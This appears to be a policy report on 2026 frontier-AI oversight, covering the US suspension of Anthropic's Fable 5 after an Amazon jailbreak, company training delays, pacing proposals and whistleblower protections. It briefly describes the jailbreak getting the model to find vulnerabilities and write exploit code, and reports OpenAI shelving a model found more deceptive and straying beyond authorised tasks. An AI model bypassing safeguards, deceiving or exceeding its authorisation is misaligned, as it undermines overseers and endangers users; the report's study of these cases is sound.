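| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Public release | OpenAI, under its own standards | Its own alignment tests | A successor came out in November | Use of its existing models and work on the successor |
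| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Start of training | Anthropic, by choice | No incident; it wanted better security and alignment | At least six weeks | Research and use of current models |
| Anthropic's future frontier models | Internal use for capability research | Anthropic, as an experiment | Concern about AI speeding up its own development | 14 days per model | Research with older models |
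| Chinese chatbots awaiting a filing | Public release | The CAC, under the 2023 measures | Documents and test questions, mainly about content | Unpublished | Training, internal use and launches abroad |

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It instead gave the model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software. Less than three months later it released a public version (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). This version, Fable 5, came out on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Only trusted partners received Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

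Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had already spent thousands of hours between them trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and that they did not object. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) cites another source who said the government had approved the release. No federal law required approval, so any such approval cannot have been a legal licence.

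The warning that changed officials' minds came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, meaning prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday, June 11, during a call with the White House about something else. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

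Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. on Friday officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get the government's permission before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model. It risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

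Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

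### Conflicting accounts

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on June 13. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Amodei refused, so the administration "reluctantly" issued the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. One official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company.

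Anthropic's side says it received an ultimatum without an explanation. According to a source there, the company was told of a "national security threat" on the 1 p.m. call but was given no details. Lutnick's letter contained no details either, and Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence. In its view, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws.

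In both accounts, officials asked for action before they issued the order, and Amodei kept the model online because he thought the problem was minor. The accounts conflict over how much warning Anthropic had and whether it knew enough to fix anything. The complaint about missing details is partly fair, since a company cannot repair a flaw that nobody has described. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so the company could at least have guessed what worried the government.

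The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Trust had already suffered after Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 foreign and domestic Mythos users. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes another report, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion with the company. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

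### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often than before. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to look for security risks itself, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

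Anthropic listed further promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It would give government testers earlier access to important models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with them, and provide computing power for their tests. It also proposed that the industry score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
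- how much work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily people can find it

A shared scale of this kind would have given both sides something more definite to argue about on June 12.

### A fast decision on disputed grounds

The order shows that a government can quickly get a privately owned model withdrawn. Fable 5 went offline little more than a day after Jassy's call and less than five hours after the letter arrived. The government did this without owning Anthropic or passing a new law, but it needed the company to obey and to control access to the models.

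The procedure was much worse. The letter gave no specific reasons, and officials had no published standard for deciding which jailbreaks were serious. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because the powers behind it were not designed for online services. A restriction on publishing software may also conflict with free-speech protections. Export controls made the order both too broad and too narrow. American customers lost the model even though officials' legal authority concerned foreigners, and the order did not address American criminals who might use the same jailbreak.

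The technical grounds also look weak on the public evidence. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had billions of dollars at stake, but it says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, also thought the government had overreacted.

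Officials still had a reasonable argument for a short suspension while experts checked the jailbreak. A jailbreak of Fable 5 matters more than the same jailbreak of a weaker model if it might give attackers access to the model's much greater abilities, and nobody could be certain on June 12 that it would not. The 18 days that the check took are harder to explain if the government's own testers thought so highly of the safeguards.

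The case may also affect what developers tell the government. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would now have to go through the administration before release, so companies have a strong reason to show officials their models early. But Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A company that expects to lose its main product over a minor finding may decide not to look for such findings, or may describe them vaguely.

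### OpenAI's shelved model

Companies have usually acted earlier, before releasing a model to the public. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

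The only legal power OpenAI used was its ordinary right to decide what to sell. Its evidence came from its own tests and was more relevant to loss of control than anything in the order against Fable 5. A government relying on outside reports, such as Amazon's, could hardly have learned this before release. But OpenAI also set the standard, judged the result and could have waived the standard.

The commercial cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to estimate. OpenAI sold other strong models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two for an improved version. The decision did not stop OpenAI from training the model's successor, and withholding a product does not by itself stop a company's staff from using it.

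### Anthropic's delay to training

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, it also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety-related work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary.

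*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company listed on the stock market, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, but the case gives little support to the idea that shareholders punish every safety delay.

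Anthropic also promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement. Anthropic can still use the new model for other internal work during the wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

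Outsiders cannot easily see whether a company keeps a promise about how it uses a model internally. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a way to check. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The auditor would know when the wait began, and the developer could not quietly substitute a different model. The auditor would still need access to the company's systems to detect forbidden use.

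### How much time these delays buy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used to fit the racing model, has estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low.

The main assumption is that Anthropic continues its other research during the six weeks. If its researchers find a better training method in December, they can use it for the model that begins training in January. If training had begun in November, they would have had to save the method for a later model. The January model therefore starts late but may be better than the November model would have been. Anthropic's existing AI systems can also keep helping with the research.

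Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, because the company would have to wait again after every new model. His median estimate is that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using their current best model, which is only slightly behind the new one.

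These figures depend on one group's model of how AI research speeds up, and Lifland emphasises that his estimates for waiting periods have wide ranges. The figures also measure only delay, whereas Anthropic postponed training partly to protect the weights from theft. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrived at almost the same time. Still, Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and nothing Anthropic has done alone has produced a delay close to that long.

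Limits on computing power might delay AI progress more than postponing a training run does, because they slow research itself, while a postponed run leaves most research untouched. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also from the AI Futures Project, roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of AI companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Gan's racing model also supported a common limit on research over other measures.

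### Filings, staged releases and export controls in China

The CAC's filing procedure routinely delays model releases in China, but outsiders cannot tell which models were delayed or for how long. The tests focus on content, so these delays show that the Chinese state can stop a release, but not that it has stopped one because the model was dangerous in the way Mythos might be.

Chinese developers also limit their models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot limits Kimi's cyber abilities. A staged release gives the developer a chance to notice problems while it still controls access. A company that limits one ability can still sell the rest of the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

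China also has new export controls on AI, which could keep a powerful model from foreign customers while people in China continued to use it. The US order cut off American users of Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Chinese online services have to verify their users' identities, so a similar order there might not have this side effect. An export control is therefore an incomplete safety measure in either country unless the government can also stop domestic use.

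### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because users never had copies of the model. They sent requests to data centres run by Anthropic or its cloud partners and lost access when those companies stopped responding.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without contacting the developer again. Other websites can host copies, and users can store them offline. If a government ordered Z.ai to withdraw a model whose weights were already public, the company could delete its own copy and end its online service, but it could not delete the copies on other people's machines.

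Fable 5's classifiers also run on the company's servers, where users cannot remove them, whereas someone running a downloaded model can leave out any separate classifier. The decision to publish an open-weight model is therefore the last chance to reliably stop its use, whether the developer is American or Chinese, state-owned or privately owned.

### Companies ask for a common rule

Many people inside AI companies doubt that their employers will slow down enough without government help. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The signers did not ask for an immediate pause and did not speak for their companies.

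One Saturday morning in September, Amodei called for a slower pace, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had taken the opposite view two days earlier.

Amodei's November essay proposed legislation that would require companies to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and outside evaluators would work inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use, but only through a defined procedure that prevented arbitrary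 or secret decisions, which Anthropic had complained about in June.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Developers would not train models that scored better than the limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think these limits would help but companies could get around them. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but predict ordinary text badly.

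These proposals are fairly good evidence that companies do not expect to make long pauses alone. Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The companies' own delays have also lasted only weeks or a few months, and several companies had already weakened earlier pledges to pause. But a chief executive who says that only governments can slow the race also gives his company an excuse to keep racing. Amodei could extend Anthropic's 14-day wait to 60 days without asking Congress, though rivals that did not follow would gain an advantage.

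### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. He had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

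The accusation is partly plausible. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators much more easily than a startup can. A common speed limit could also make it harder for a company in second place to overtake the leader. Anthropic would benefit from both effects.

Other parts of the plan do not fit the accusation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that federal rules should be mainly a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for one weak national law and immunity from lawsuits. The waiting period would also apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would mostly burden the leading developers. Congress could reduce the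 remaining risk of capture by exempting small developers and having the government choose and pay the evaluators.

Amodei's proposal could be right even if it is self-interested. Lifland opposes Amodei on several points and wants a much longer slowdown, but he supports the requirements for testing, risk assessment and resident evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block models. He expects bitter disputes over individual decisions because the science of measuring risk is so poor, but he prefers this to letting companies judge their own work.

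### Whether states pause their own programmes

No government is publicly known to have paused its own frontier AI programme for safety. The US order stopped a private company's product, and the Pentagon removed Claude over contract terms. When Mythos 5 returned on June 26, federal agencies were among the first to get it, several days before the public could use Fable 5 again. That fit the government's worry that strangers would get around the safeguards, but it also shows that officials were willing to use the more dangerous version themselves.

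Governments have paused programmes in other fields. NASA grounded its space shuttles for more than two years after Columbia broke up in 2003. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous, and it did not resume funding until December 2017. So a long pause is possible under state control, and both of these pauses lasted far longer than any delay by an AI company. However, neither programme was in a close race with a foreign rival, and NASA grounded the shuttles only after seven astronauts had died.

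The lack of AI examples may mean little, because private companies build most frontier models and governments have had few programmes of their own to pause. A classified project could also have stopped for safety reasons without the public knowing.

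## Evidence on whistleblowing in companies, government and China

Employees usually learn that a model is dangerous before any overseer does. If an engineer finds that her employer skipped a safety test, whom she may lawfully tell, what would protect her afterwards and what she could lose all depend heavily on where she works.

| Where she works | What she is likely to know | Whom she may tell | Main protection | What she could lose |
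|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company in California | Test results, internal use, pressure to release | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | SB 53, if her job concerns safety risks | Job, shares |
| American defence contractor | Whether the product meets the contract | Also Congress, inspectors general and the officials who supervise the contract | Federal contractor law | Job, security clearance |
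| American intelligence agency | Secret capabilities and how officials use them | Managers, an inspector general, the intelligence committees of Congress | Review inside the executive branch | Clearance, career, and liberty if she goes to the press |
| Chinese AI company | Much the same as in California | Managers and the authorities | General rules against retaliation | Job, and possibly trouble with the police if she goes public |

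### Secrecy terms and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms.

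That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks the signers feared involved no illegal act. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against criticism about risk, and to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts.

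An agreement to stay silent can work even if the company never goes to court. People who signed and kept quiet gave outsiders no sign that the agreement existed, so outsiders learned of OpenAI's terms only because a few people were willing to risk a great deal of money.

### What American and European law protects

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report safety incidents and forbids them to punish employees who give certain warnings. This protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their directors on the reports at least once a quarter.

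SB 53 protects a warning about danger only if the danger is catastrophic, which according to Sayidali and colleagues means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face would have struggled to show that it met this threshold. The law also protects reports of violations of SB 53 itself, so she would have had a better chance if she could point to one. A researcher who works on training and notices a danger in passing may not qualify for protection at all.

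A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and in August 2026 its protection extended to breaches of the AI Act. That act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an engineer can report a neglected assessment without proving that a disaster was likely. If her employer punishes her, it has to prove that it had another reason. She may also go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But the AI Act exempts systems built only for military or national security purposes, so staff on a secret government project probably could not use this protection.

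The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop employers from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August, and both will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them.

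### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

Protection against retaliation is hard to enforce because an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation, and that the remaining staff can see this.

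A larger dispute followed in the autumn, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their replies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. Balesni, who had helped investigate the attack, said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing any company intellectual property.

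Wang said the company fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access. OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader at the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers.

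Both sides could be partly right. A company needs rules about who reads an executive's email, and an employee can break such a rule while also annoying managers by talking to outsiders. OpenAI has described its evidence only in general terms, so outsiders can't determine why the three were fired. The firings could still discourage others from speaking out. In their open letter, the three wrote that communications about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

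SB 53 might not protect Korbak and Balesni even if their account is entirely correct, because METR is a private nonprofit and the law does not list private evaluators among those to whom staff may report. This gap is serious because the US relies on such evaluators for much of what it knows about developers' internal practices. Congress or California could close it by protecting what employees tell any evaluator the company has formally admitted.

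### What a resignation tells an overseer

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a public post on September 8, 2026. He wrote that both companies were racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure it was under, not that it was fake. Coxon also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such technology.

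Coxon's post reached far more people than a confidential report would have. It drew more than 100 million views within days and helped bring three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation (The News International, *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress*, 2026). The New York City Council's speaker invited him to testify in October (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). But the attention did not quickly produce a law, and that September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

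David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks after Coxon left Anthropic. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI hurried from launch to launch and left too little room for care. He added that its method of releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as systems became more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

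A resignation is good evidence that someone is sincerely worried, because few people give up a well-paid job for a belief they do not hold. It is much weaker evidence about any particular model. In a formal report, an employee might state that a named team cut a test from ten days to three, and a regulator could then demand the test logs. Coxon's post gave a regulator nothing comparable to check. Robinson's essay is more useful because an investigator could ask him which of the 12 reports his team had to rush and what they left out.

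One weakness of formal reports is that managers can ignore them in private. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If that is right, the executives had the information and did not act on it. A public resignation at least makes it harder for executives to pretend that nobody objected.

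The value of a resignation as a warning also depends on whether the person leaving is free to explain it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning the next day and kept his job. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Joseph Rotblat, by contrast, could not tell even his colleagues why he was leaving the Manhattan Project. An overseer watching departures from a secret state project would see only that people had left.

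### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked more people to follow Coxon. In an open letter to researchers at frontier companies, Bengio (2026) argues that their safety work does too little to slow a dangerous race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue his own research. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own part of it safer.

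Bengio concedes that employees have "vastly more information and resources than the public". That is the best reason to stay, at least for someone who would use the information. Suppose ten employees see evidence that a safety test was rigged. Two of them care a great deal about safety and would each report it with a probability of 40 percent, while the other eight would each do so with a probability of 2 percent. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is

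1 − (0.6)² × (0.98)⁸ ≈ 69 percent.

If the two safety-minded employees have already left, the chance that someone speaks up falls to 15 percent. The numbers are invented, but the drop would be large whenever most of the willingness to speak up came from a few people who then left.

The same calculation supports Bengio if fear of dismissal has made the two employees no more willing to report than their colleagues. The company would then lose only two ordinary potential reporters when they left. Their departure might slow it down, and they could do more good elsewhere. Bengio wants them to consider groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safe AI, so he has an interest in persuading them. For oversight, the best destination would be a body that examines developers, such as CAISI or METR. Both need people who know how frontier companies work, and a former insider knows which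 documents to ask for.

### Civil servants, contractors and intelligence staff

American civil servants already have the protection Grassley wants for AI employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers them if they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one broke a law. A separate law gives employees of defence contractors similar protection. An engineer at a company that builds AI for the Pentagon may therefore have wider federal protection than one at a company that sells only to the public.

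The protection is weaker in practice. Civil servants who suffer retaliation can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the board had too few members to issue final decisions from January 2017 to March 2022. A dismissed employee could win before one of its judges and then wait years for the board to decide the agency's appeal.

A. Ernest Fitzgerald's case shows how an agency can punish someone without openly firing him for what he said. In November 1968 Fitzgerald, a civilian cost expert for the Air Force, told a congressional committee that the programme to buy Lockheed's C-5A transport aircraft might run about $2 billion over budget and had met unexpected technical problems. Soon afterwards the Air Force told him that his permanent civil-service status had been a computer error. It took away his work on major weapons and gave him trivial assignments, such as reviewing the costs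 of a bowling alley in Thailand. In January 1970 he lost his job in what the Air Force called a reorganisation.

A White House aide, Alexander Butterfield, had written in a memo that Fitzgerald was a top-notch cost expert but "must be given very low marks in loyalty". In 1973 the Civil Service Commission ordered the Air Force to take Fitzgerald back. It found that the Air Force had dismissed him for personal reasons, but did not find that it had retaliated for his testimony. He got his old duties back only after a settlement in 1982, more than 13 years after he testified. In the same month, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that he could not sue former president Richard Nixon for damages over Nixon's official acts.

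Fitzgerald at least had a committee willing to hear him in public. He was also reporting costs, which any legislator can understand, whereas an AI engineer might have to persuade a committee that a test result was misleading. Colonel Burton faced a similar attempt to move him aside during the Bradley dispute, and he also needed allies in Congress.

Intelligence staff have fewer options. The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes agencies such as the CIA and the NSA, and the president can exclude other units whose main work is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Employees of these agencies and units can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. The law forbids retaliation, but employees generally cannot sue, so they have to seek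 a remedy within the executive branch. An agency can also suspend an employee's security clearance, which she needs to do her job, and courts rarely review that decision.

This route depends on senior officials. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had judged it credible and urgent. Trump dismissed that inspector general in April 2020 and about 17 other inspectors general in January 2025.

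Classification also means that employees cannot safely go to the press. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, had supported an internal complaint about a wasteful surveillance programme before he spoke to a journalist. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, which does not let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public. The case collapsed a year later and he pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour, but he had lost his career. Engineers on a government AI project within an intelligence agency would work under these rules instead of those for ordinary civil servants.

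### Rewards for exposing fraud

Whistleblowers in the United States can sometimes receive money as well as legal protection. The False Claims Act allows a private person to sue a company that has defrauded the government. It was passed in 1863, and Congress strengthened it in 1986 after defence scandals. The whistleblower files the case in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. A company that loses pays up to three times the damage plus penalties. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25 percent of the money if the government joins the case and 25 to 30 percent if it does not.

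If an AI company charged the Pentagon $10 million for safety tests it never ran, it might have to pay $30 million, and an employee who exposed this with the government's help would receive between $4.5 million and $7.5 million. That could outweigh losing a job and even valuable shares. But the law covers only false claims on public money, so an employee whose company told the same lie to ordinary customers could not use it. Nor could an employee of a federal laboratory, since the government cannot defraud itself in this sense. The incentive is therefore strongest in the contractor arrangement that Aschenbrenner expects.

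There is reasonable evidence that such rewards work. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 percent to light, and industry regulators and the media 13 percent each. Those officially responsible for finding fraud found relatively little of it, with auditors accounting for 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, for 7 percent.

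In health care, where the government is a major customer and the False Claims Act often applies, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in industries where the Act's rewards for whistleblowers were not available. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. Other differences between industries might also affect reporting, for instance if nurses and billing clerks can see fraud more easily than factory workers can. The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered, so it cannot show how many employees knew of a fraud and stayed silent.

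If California paid whistleblowers 30 percent of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, a report of one violation would earn at most $300,000. That is far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked in 2024, so a reward tied to fines would have to be much larger to persuade employees of AI companies to report violations. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would provide remedies after retaliation but no reward.

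### How common retaliation is

Of the employees Dyck and colleagues could identify by name, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. These people exposed large frauds in public, so they probably fared worse than employees who quietly tell a manager about a problem.

Surveys give a broader view, but their estimates of retaliation vary widely. When the Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees in 2010, about a third of those who believed others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced retaliation or threats of it. Among American workers who had reported misconduct, 44 percent told the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit, in 2017 that they had suffered retaliation, and 79 percent said so in 2020. Employers probably did not become that much more vindictive in three years,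 so the wording of the survey or the mix of respondents may explain part of the rise.

The government figure is lower than either company figure, but the surveys covered different groups and used different questions. Respondents may also mistake an ordinary setback for retaliation, or fail to recognise retaliation when they are passed over for promotion. None of these surveys was specifically about AI developers.

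### Reporting in China

The Chinese government wants insiders to report some dangers to it. In 2019 the State Council told regulators to reward and protect whistleblowers inside companies. Under rules from 2018, people who report serious workplace hazards or concealed accidents can receive up to 300,000 yuan. Since December 2021, market regulators have been able to pay up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for reports of major violations, and they may raise the rate for insiders. Workplace safety law also forbids employers to punish staff who report hazards. These rules were written for mines, factories, food and medicines, so they would not clearly cover an engineer who reported a dangerous model capability.

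Speaking outside official channels is riskier, as the case of the doctor Li Wenliang shows. On December 30, 2019, Li told a private group of fellow doctors on the messaging app WeChat about patients in Wuhan with a SARS-like illness. He meant the warning only for colleagues, so that they could protect themselves. Police summoned him on January 3 and made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements. He caught the new coronavirus at work and died on February 7. After widespread public anger, a national investigation found in March that the reprimand was improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised to his family.

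China already had an official system for reporting unusual infections. Li's case shows that such a system does not protect people who share the same facts informally, and informal warnings matter when officials are slow to react. Local police can also punish a warning that the central government later praises.

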